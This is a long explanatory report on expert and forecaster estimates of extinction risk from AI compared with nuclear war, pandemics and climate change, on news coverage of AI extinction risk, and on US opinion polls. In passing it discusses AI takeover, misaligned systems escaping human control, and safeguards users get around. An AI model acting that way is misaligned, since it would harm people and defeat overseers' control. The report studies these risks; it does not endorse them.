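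| Median expert: AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the median probability of a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Neither 2100 figure is higher than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for the same threshold, although AI has since advanced faster than most of them expected. This counts against the impression that expert alarm has steadily risen, but it does not show that anyone has become calmer, because the panels consist of different people.

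Other recent figures are much higher because they use a much lower threshold for harm. Experts on the same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who were sceptical about extinction, gave 70%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm there meant at least a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify through financial losses alone.

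*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three of the five percentage points. AI's contribution is eight times the superforecasters' 2022 figure and the same as the AI experts', though the Metaculus forecast uses a looser standard because it includes near-extinction.

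In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among human researchers. More expensive models tended to give higher answers. Kauk thinks the models mostly repeat what people have written, and almost a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so their answers should not be counted as 241 more expert opinions. A person who asks several chatbots about the risk will get the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans.

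### How each danger could kill, and what supports the estimates

The four dangers also differ in how much evidence there is about them. Scientists can calculate much of what would happen in a nuclear war or as the climate changes, and they have centuries of records on natural pandemics, but they have no such calculations or records for a hostile superintelligence.

| Risk | How it could kill | Worst toll with some evidence behind it | Could it kill everyone? | Basis of the estimates | Who keeps watch |
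|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Takeover, weapons, or loss of food and land | None; nobody has a tested model | Disputed | Arguments, tests of current models, expert opinion | National AI institutes, outside evaluators, the companies |
| Pandemics | Infection, then breakdown of essential services | About one person in ten (Black Death) | Very unlikely if natural; nobody can exclude it if engineered | Records of outbreaks; laboratory science | World Health Organization, national health agencies |
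| Nuclear war | Blast, fire and radiation, then famine | Over 5 billion, in a model | Probably not with present arsenals | Weapons physics, climate and crop models | International Atomic Energy Agency, arms treaties |
| Climate change | Heat, failed harvests, disease, conflict | No agreed figure | Very unlikely | Temperature records, climate models | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |

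Most of the dead in a large nuclear war would probably starve. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests even in countries that were not bombed. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. These estimates depend heavily on how much soot the fires produce, which researchers dispute. Even under the larger estimate, about three billion people would survive. That is consistent with the RAND team's conclusion that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, and with Ord's remark that there is no known scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would do so.

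Both judgments assume arsenals of roughly the present size. Ord thinks the number of warheads will probably rise. He points to the war in Ukraine and to New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian weapons, which was due to expire in February 2026 with no possibility of renewal. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of private funding for work on nuclear peace, has also withdrawn its support. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this doesn't show that the risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting through those 81 years without nuclear war. Over a century, the same yearly chance gives a 63% chance of nuclear war.

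Of these risks, pandemics have by far the best historical record. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, just under 3% of the world's population. Covid may have killed more than 25 million, or about 0.3%. The age of the human species also puts a rough upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and a species facing a 0.1% risk of extinction per century would have only a 5% chance of lasting that long. The true risk is therefore probably lower than 0.1% per century, although only a species that survived could make this calculation, and crowded cities and air travel have changed how disease spreads.

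None of that helps with an engineered pathogen, whose designer could combine properties that rarely occur together in nature. Ord worries in particular about experiments that make existing viruses deadlier or more infectious, because pathogens have escaped from laboratories more often than people realise. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the XPT's forecasts as the "gold standard" for biological catastrophe, but only in the sense that nothing better is feasible, and notes that experts and superforecasters disagree substantially. Covid gave reasons for both optimism and concern. Several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and public unity lasted only a few months.

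The physics is the best understood part of the risk from climate change. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself warm the planet by about 1.2°C, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour raise that figure. For forty years scientists could say only that the total was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC has since narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C, and puts the chance that it is below 5°C at 95%. Emissions are also well below the worst pathways that researchers used to model. Most of the existential danger lay in those extremes, so Ord lowered his estimate. He points out that people reduced emissions by acting, whereas the narrower range showed that the danger had been smaller all along.

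The number of people a given amount of warming would kill is much less certain. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists had neglected the worst cases, in which famine, extreme weather, disease and war make one another worse. They called for research on these cases but did not estimate a death toll. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* takes the position, common among people who rank such risks, that climate change does tremendous harm and may make other threats worse but is unlikely to cause extinction. Climate change could still kill many millions of people, so a low extinction figure is not a good reason to neglect it.

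The institutions that deal with these risks are also unequal. The IPCC can only report, but it has had decades to build a shared body of evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material but has no authority over the arsenals of the great powers. Ord thought very highly of the World Health Organization and the American Centers for Disease Control until they disappointed him during Covid. For AI, the United States and Britain each founded a safety institute in late 2023, around the time that 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. An institute that tests models can warn a company, but this is much weaker than the power to stop a release.

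### How AI could make the other three worse

The columns of such a table overlap. If a chatbot helps a terrorist design a virus that kills a billion people, the deaths belong under both AI and pandemics, and adding the two risks together counts them twice. Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others regarded nuclear war and disease as substantial dangers in their own right.

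Biology is the clearest case. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, and fewer still are also able to. Ord worries that language models increase the number who are able. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly virus given the means. If 10,000 people have the skill, the chance that one of them would do so is about 1 in 1,000. If better tools give the skill to ten million people, the expected number who would do so is one. In 2025, AI companies introduced safeguards against biological misuse to try to limit how many people gain the skill. Screening, cleaner indoor air and faster detection of new viruses would help whether or not those safeguards work.

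AI could make nuclear war more likely even if humans keep control of launches. Automated warning systems could mistake an exercise for an attack, or give leaders less time to question a warning. A country that feared an AI-assisted strike on its missiles might also fire them sooner. Forecasters on the 2026 panel listed autonomous and AI-assisted weapons among the more likely sources of a serious AI disaster, behind critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks.

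AI's effect on climate risk is weaker and less direct. Data centres add to demand for electricity, some of which comes from fossil fuels, but they would have to add an enormous amount to make the extreme warming that the IPCC now considers unlikely plausible again. RAND studied a different danger, the deliberate overheating of the planet. AI might also reduce each of these risks, for example by speeding up work on vaccines, and the forecasts above do not separate such reductions from the increases.

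### How far the numbers can bear weight

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of existential risk from AI. Grace and colleagues report that when the tournament's organisers asked college graduates about this risk in different ways, the typical answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. The low answers came from people who had to reply in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that researchers who meant a tiny fraction of a per cent would have written 0% or 1% rather than 5%, and that people who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. This is a fair defence of the survey, but it would be stronger if someone had tested the "1 in X" format, with the same kind of examples, on AI researchers.

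The choice of respondents matters almost as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a Harvard event on the subject chose the 40–60% band, while the median AI researcher answered 5% to a nearly identical question. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, though the organisers had also changed the wording and offered bands instead of a blank space. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement for which AI is a main concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out before the end.

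Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a similar complaint about AI Impacts and links its survey to the same movement. The organisers have a good answer. Their invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", they paid respondents $50, and about 95% of those who started reached the last page. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed believers cannot be producing the figure. But this also means that much of the "expert" median comes from people with no particular expertise in the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* likewise found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

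Forecasters can estimate the odds of a pandemic by counting past ones, as Samotsvety did, but AI extinction has no such base rate because no one has observed a species build a superintelligence. Estimates therefore depend mostly on what AI is compared with. The risk looks tiny if AI resembles earlier technologies, none of which has caused extinction, and large if it resembles the arrival of a more capable species. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps of experts along these lines, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

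Physical models have a different weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million chance that nuclear war causes extinction. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, and the danger in that case is 1 in 100, the total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

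or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the model's answer. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility of error. This is a reason not to round the nuclear and climate figures down to zero. It has less force for AI, where the estimates are already large and nobody claims to have calculated them.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with financial incentives to persuade others, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. Participants in an online discussion attributed this partly to slow threads, hasty notes and having no way to call an opponent and argue. Part of the disagreement was about timing. Asked to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey raised their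 extinction figure from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of the shorter-term forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also underestimated progress. They thought AI would take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but AI systems were solving such problems within three. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts, who were more worried about extinction, were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and individual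 accuracy had almost no correlation with a person's views on extinction. Errors about how fast AI improves are a reason to revise the part of an extinction estimate that depends on timing, but they are little evidence of what a very capable system would do.

The institute also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say, as a substitute for waiting until 2100. Those who did this best gave lower risks, with the top fifth of superforecasters putting the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%. Hadshar warns against giving this result much weight, because superforecasters did well mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

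### The case for using them anyway

AI Impacts defends using rough estimates, though a reader might reasonably prefer none. It argues that every policy on AI already relies on a guess about how dangerous AI is, whether or not anyone writes the odds down, and that a large group's rough guess is usually better than an unstated guess by whoever is in charge. The survey also disproved the claim people used to make that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it were true.

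The two groups in the tournament disagreed about the probability of extinction from AI by a factor of about eight, but both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among the risks, so that decision did not depend on which group was right. When superforecasters had to allocate $50 billion from scratch, they put nuclear war first instead. The more sceptical group's estimate for AI was only 0.38%, but with eight billion people alive, that amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. A critic can object that multiplying an uncertain probability by an enormous number of deaths will justify almost any expense. The objection has some force when the probability is one in a billion, but less when it is one in 260 and comes from the more sceptical group.

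Other decisions depend heavily on the size of the risk. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that Ord's central claim, that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk, depends on his high risk estimates for AI and engineered pandemics being about right. Someone deciding whether to halt AI research altogether, and give up whatever cures and growth it would bring, also needs to know whether the risk is nearer 0.4% or 40%, which no existing method can determine.

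A forecaster's comparisons are probably more reliable than their percentages. Someone who overestimates every risk by a factor of ten still ranks the risks correctly and gets the ratio between two scenarios right. The median expert on the 2026 panel thought an AI catastrophe this century was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists both said this was because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. A government that can influence the pace of AI could act on that ratio without knowing whether the true figures are 2% and 10% or 0.2% and 1%.

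## How much news coverage AI extinction risk receives

News coverage of AI extinction risk is easier to measure than the risk itself. Collecting alarming headlines cannot test Freethink's claim that doomsday scenarios flooded the press in 2023, because the media publish so much about AI that even a rare theme appears in thousands of articles. Any figure for extinction's share of coverage also needs a stated denominator, since extinction could make up a large part of the coverage of AI's dangers but a small part of all AI coverage, or of the news as a whole.

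### Extinction among the harms that journalists report

The most direct test comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. From about 1.2 million web addresses, they kept only articles from national news outlets with a usable rating for political bias, which left 163,314. Paywalls and missing pages prevented most downloads, so the final sample contains 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

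GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the articles and summarised 47,731 such effects, nearly three per article. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and the model sorted the rest.

| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception, weakened journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, bias, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
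| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, misalignment, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles, or about 1,180, and ranked fifth of the six categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several kinds of harm. Economic harms, which are only part of the first category, appeared in 25.3% of the articles, three and a half times as many.

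The 7.24% is a share of articles that report harm, and most articles in the sample reported none. Existential risks appeared in about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles. Even that figure probably overstates how much journalists wrote about extinction. An article is included if it raises the danger at all, so a long article on office software that quotes one worried scientist counts as much as an article entirely about the danger. The category also includes misaligned systems and wars that people fail to prevent because they have lost control of AI, neither of which necessarily leads to extinction.

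Sorting errors could push the figure the other way. GPT-4o averaged only 0.60 across the categories on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers therefore kept only the six of their twelve categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases that the human coders had found. The ranking of fifth out of six doesn't show how existential risks compare with the dropped categories, which include concentrated power and system failures. If the model found only 70% of the existential cases and raised no false alarms, the true share would be roughly 10%. Existential risks would then rank above content safety but still below privacy, which appeared in 13.6% of the articles.

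Studies with other methods and samples had similar findings. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed three prominent American dailies and found a cautious tone, with more emphasis on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures. Stories were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own products. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after the chatbot's launch. Its main themes are education, professional work, governance and social inclusion, so the first study probably did not miss a large number of extinction stories by covering only English.

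Some researchers complain instead that news coverage of AI is too uncritical. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, who found that most of the research reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" of AI. It also acknowledges plenty of sensational stories about killer robots and existential risk. Both observations can be true, because sensational stories can be common and still make up a small share of coverage.

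### Which outlets write about it most

Allaham and colleagues found that articles about AI's harms mentioned existential risks most often in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and least often in Africa. The share in North America was 6.7%. In their discussion, they rank existential risks fourth in Europe, but their own percentages put them fifth there too, behind content safety at 11.5%. In every region, articles mentioned societal harms most, and far more often than existential risks.

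Coverage of existential risks differed modestly with outlets' political leaning. These risks appeared in 9.1% of the articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Outlets near the centre reported fewer risks of nearly every kind. The share among right-leaning outlets in Oceania reached 23.1%, the highest anywhere, but these outlets supplied very few of the region's articles, so a handful of stories could have produced that figure.

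A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), looked more closely at the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. It used a standard list of seven risk categories compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and GPT-4o sorted the harms much more accurately, scoring 0.90. Coverage of some subjects differed widely between countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles about AI's harms but only 25.1% of Israeli ones.

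The MIT list has no category for extinction, so stories about it fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with stories about chatbots that give wrong answers and safeguards that users can easily get around. This category's share of coverage was highest in Israel, at 21.4%, and the United States, at 20.0%, but those figures include many stories about ordinary malfunctions, so they don't measure extinction's share. They may also leave out stories about people gradually giving up their autonomy to machines, because the list places loss of human agency under human-computer interaction, which got the least coverage of the seven categories.

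Within the safety category, left-leaning American outlets described systems that lacked a moral compass and relied on flimsy guardrails, while right-leaning ones were more likely to describe AI wiping out humankind or escaping human control. This fits the first study's finding that the right mentions existential risks more often. But the right's largest category was malicious use, at 43.1%, and the examples included fears that the government would make AI "woke" or use it against conservative opinion. The percentages for right-leaning outlets are based on only about 460 of the 7,893 articles from American outlets.

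A gloomy tone may also make the press seem preoccupied with disaster. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the morals of 8,924 news stories about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories leaned towards morals about risk, greed, exploitation and bias, and away from prosperity and cooperation. They were 15.1 percentage points more likely than stories from the other regions to carry a cautionary moral.

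Piper and Pearman then checked whether AI was the cause by adding 4,000 stories that were not mainly about AI. North American outlets were more negative about other topics too. In their statistical model, a North American story had a 33.1% chance of being negative if it was about AI and a 40.8% chance if it was about something else. Once they allowed for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. It stayed positive whichever newspaper they left out, which suggests that some extra caution about AI remains. Greed and bias are complaints about companies and products, though, and a story can warn about both without mentioning human extinction. The articles stop in September 2024, so they don't show how the tone has changed since.

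### Coverage that comes in bursts

Journalists were writing about loss of control of AI long before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz studied thirty years of AI coverage in the *New York Times* and found growing concern about it, alongside hopes for uses such as healthcare, according to a summary in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). A gradual trend can still include sudden surges that an average hides. Suppose 2% of AI articles discussed extinction in each of 33 months and 20% did in one other month, with the same number of articles each month. The average over the 34 months would be about 2.5%, which would seem too low to a reader who remembered the exceptional month.

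A dataset of 1.1 million online articles from November 2022 to June 2026 shows such surges month by month. It includes only articles about both generative AI, which produces text or images, and its governance. The researchers who built the dataset scored each month for six frames, or angles on the subject, such as opportunity, regulation, or risk and safety. An article counted towards a frame only if it contained relevant keywords and a second, automated check of its overall meaning confirmed the match.

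The score for risk and safety quadrupled from 0.41 in September 2023 to a peak of 1.63 in October, the month before governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. It reached 1.52 in January 2024 and then fell unevenly, with smaller peaks in October 2024 and June 2025. By June 2026 it was 0.25, about 15% of its highest level. It averaged 0.32 in the first half of 2026, slightly below its average of 0.37 in the first nine months of 2023, before the surge.

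The risk and safety frame combines existential concerns with every other kind of harm and threat, so a month of stories about unsafe chatbots could raise the score even if none mentioned extinction. The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 shows how poorly the frame tracks coverage of extinction risk. The score fell from 0.41 in April to 0.35 in May and 0.31 in June, although the statement was a prominent story. A monthly average can hide a one-day story, and because the score measures emphasis, it can fall while the number of articles expressing worry rises.

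Regulation scored higher than risk and safety in 41 of the 44 months, but the researchers had selected articles partly for words about regulation, which would have favored that frame. It is therefore safer to compare one frame's scores over time than to compare two frames.

News coverage of harms that have already happened shows a similar difference between the number of stories and their share of AI news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and of hazards that could lead to them. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. For example, if reports of incidents doubled from 50 to 100 while all AI stories rose from 1,000 to 4,000, the share would drop from 5% to 2.5%.

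The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports of AI incidents and hazards into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes make up a growing share of the reports, some a shrinking share, and others fluctuate. "Present harms" therefore covers several subjects that also compete with one another for coverage, and one may be losing coverage while another gains it. The OECD's data are a poor guide to coverage of extinction risk, because that coverage is mostly about predictions rather than events.

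### Compared with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics

AI as a whole gets far more news coverage than climate change. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets using Media Cloud, an open tool for searching news archives. From January 2025 to June 2026, about 10% of all stories mentioned AI and about 2% mentioned climate change.

The 10% includes every story that mentions AI, whether it is about share prices, homework or a new phone, so it overstates coverage of extinction risk. Extinction would have to come up in one in five AI stories to match climate change's 2%. If the 2.8% from Allaham and colleagues' sample still held in Simon's period, stories mentioning existential risk from AI would make up about 0.3% of the news, roughly a seventh of climate change's share.

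This estimate is rough because it combines two samples from different years. It also understates coverage of AI extinction risk relative to climate coverage, because most climate stories are about subjects such as floods, emissions targets and electric cars, not the end of humanity. A like-for-like comparison would count only climate stories about the threat of deaths on an enormous scale.

Simon also searched for stories that mentioned both subjects and found them in about 0.05% of the total. If the two subjects had appeared independently of each other, about 0.2% of stories would have mentioned both. Reporters apparently treat them as separate beats, even though data centres use a great deal of electricity. Yet the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that a study of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September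 2023 found that all three commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Such comparisons may be much more common in a few leading newspapers than in the other outlets Media Cloud searches.

A simple count of articles can mislead. For example, an article about a new law may compare AI to the atom bomb in its second paragraph and leave the reader with a vivid sense of danger. A researcher who assigns each article one main topic would file it under regulation, while one who counts every mention would treat it as equal to a full-length investigation of whether AI could cause extinction.

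Simon did not search for nuclear war or pandemics, so his figures do not show how coverage of AI compares with coverage of either. A researcher could run the same search for them on Media Cloud, but the choice of search terms would affect the results even more than it does for AI. "Nuclear" also returns stories about power stations and hospital scans, and "pandemic" returns articles about how offices have changed since Covid. A useful comparison would require reading a sample of stories on each of the four dangers and counting how many discuss the possible death of a large part of humanity.

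### What a share of articles leaves out

Because people read articles one at a time, a topic can seem heavily covered even when it makes up a small share of the total. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in Europe's mainstream online media between January 2022 and July 2025. If 2.8% of them mentioned existential risk, that would be about 8,200 articles, or more than six a day. Someone looking for the subject could read about it every day, and a website that recommends articles similar to those people click on could make it seem like the main story about AI.

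Articles also differ greatly in how many people see them. Suppose a hypothetical news site publishes 100 articles about AI in a month, three of them about extinction. The editors put those three at the top of the home page, where each gets a million readers, and the other 97 get 20,000 readers each. Extinction is then the subject of 3% of the articles and 61% of the reading. Article counts like those above would be the same if the editors had put the three articles where few people saw them.

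Headlines reach people who never open the article, and editors often write them to be more dramatic than the text. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) attempts to measure "AI anxiety" in the headlines of European and American newspapers, using an index based on whether they portray AI as alien, opaque and independent of people. A headline about a driverless car whose behavior nobody can explain might also count as anxious, so the index would have to be combined with a count of topics to measure coverage of extinction risk.

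An evening television bulletin has room for fewer stories than a newspaper, and the first story gets the most emphasis. In mid-September 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies had supported a slowdown, ABC and NBC both opened their evening news with warnings about AI, according to Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that exists to criticise the mainstream media, and he calls the coverage hysterical. His description of the tone may be biased, but he had little reason to misreport which story came first. A study that counted online articles would miss these broadcasts, or would count them as two items among thousands if the networks also published transcripts.

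Posts on social media can reach more people than either. In February 2026 an AI investor posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". It got well over 100 million views, according to *AI could kill all humans!* by the newsletter writer Stewartson (2026), who regards such posts as propaganda for the industry. The essay was about how fast AI was advancing, not specifically about extinction, and a view on X means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. If only one view in a hundred led to a reading, the essay still had a million readers, more than most newspaper articles get. A single example cannot show whether extinction gets more attention on social media than deepfakes or lost jobs. To find out, researchers would need view counts for a representative sample of posts about each.

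The amount of coverage is a poor measure of its quality. The French media critic Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, described a week of September coverage as a media panic that delighted the AI industry. The *Irish Times* columnist Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained more mildly that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". A newspaper could fix that problem by publishing more articles that explain the arguments about extinction, but someone who already thought there was too much coverage would take the higher article count as a sign that it had got worse.

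Critics in Ireland, France and the United States all noticed the same surge within about a week, so it was clearly real. Its size is unclear because the sample that gives extinction's share most directly ends in October 2024, and the dataset of 1.1 million articles and Simon's comparison both end in June 2026. A proper study would compare the same outlets before and after September, recording each story's main subject, its position on the page or in the bulletin, and the size of its audience. It would also have to run for at least a year, because the burst of coverage in October 2023 looked just as large at the time and had mostly faded within five months.

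## What the public believes about AI extinction and how high it ranks

In one American poll taken during the burst of coverage in September 2026, nearly three-quarters of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when another pollster asked voters around the start of June for their top two issues, only 6% listed AI for any reason.

These polls measured different things. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a specific risk. Salience is how high they rank an issue among everything else that matters to them. Judged likelihood is how probable they think the outcome is. An airline passenger may dread a crash, know that one is extremely unlikely, and spend the flight thinking about her mother's operation. A pollster could describe her as terrified, calm or indifferent, depending on the question.

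### How worried people say they are

The highest American figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand can truthfully be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, so the 38% is probably a better guide than the combined 73% to how many people are seriously worried.

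Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose humans (52%) than AI agents (33%). The takeover argument is about the second danger, so many of the 73% may mainly fear something else, and the figure does not measure how many people expect machines to seize power. The two fears do overlap, since a malicious person with an obedient AI system might also threaten everyone, and people who chose one danger may worry nearly as much about the other.

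On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll finding that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harming people covers much more than extinction, and would include a driverless car hitting a cyclist. The same poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Public concern about AI continued into October. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October, in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was moving too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

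People are worried even though they distrust many of those who warn them. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But about half of the 2,064 adults polled by the research firm Public First for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, while only 26% thought the warnings were marketing (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). These findings are consistent, because people can distrust a company's leaders and still believe them when they call their own product dangerous.

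Younger people and people who use AI worry more about it causing human extinction. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov found that 60% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The figure was 63% among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often and 37% among those who never did. These two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users were not simply more anxious in general. But young adults probably use AI more than older adults do, so age may explain part of the difference between users and non-users.

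### How likely they think it is

Estimates of how many Americans expect AI to end humanity range from about one in six to nearly two in three. YouGov asked about likelihood in the same 2023 poll and again for Yahoo News in October 2025, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and Jain (2026) reports the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The September figures are from the *Politico* poll.

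| Date | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | Advanced AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | That risk is "almost certain" | 17% |

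The figure fell from 53% to 27% in about eight months, which growing alarm cannot explain. The fall may partly be because The Argument surveyed registered voters, while YouGov surveyed all adults. The polls' wording also differed. Someone who imagines AI wrecking civilisation and leaving a few million survivors could agree that it would "destroy humanity" but not that humanity would go extinct.

The *Politico* question differs more from the others because *Politico* asked how large the risk is, not whether the event is likely. Someone who agrees with the typical AI researcher that there is a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction would tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. The same person might tell *Politico* that the risk is moderate or even significant, since most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. So people with the same beliefs could produce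 both the 27% and the 63%.

The headline figure also depends on which answers are combined. The 63% includes the 17% who called the risk almost certain, the 20% who called it significant and the 26% who called it moderate. The Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) added the 15% who thought the risk was small, and reported that 78% of Americans see some risk that AI will destroy humanity. Only 7% said there was none. Counting only "almost certain" would give 17%, and adding "significant" would give 37%.

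None of the questions in the table has a deadline, so a respondent who expects extinction in 2900 can give the same answer as one who expects it before 2030. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about extinction from any cause within various periods. About half (51%) thought it at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, and 18% within ten. Many people probably use "somewhat likely" to mean "I wouldn't rule it out", because taken literally, the 18% were more pessimistic about the coming decade than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were about the whole century.

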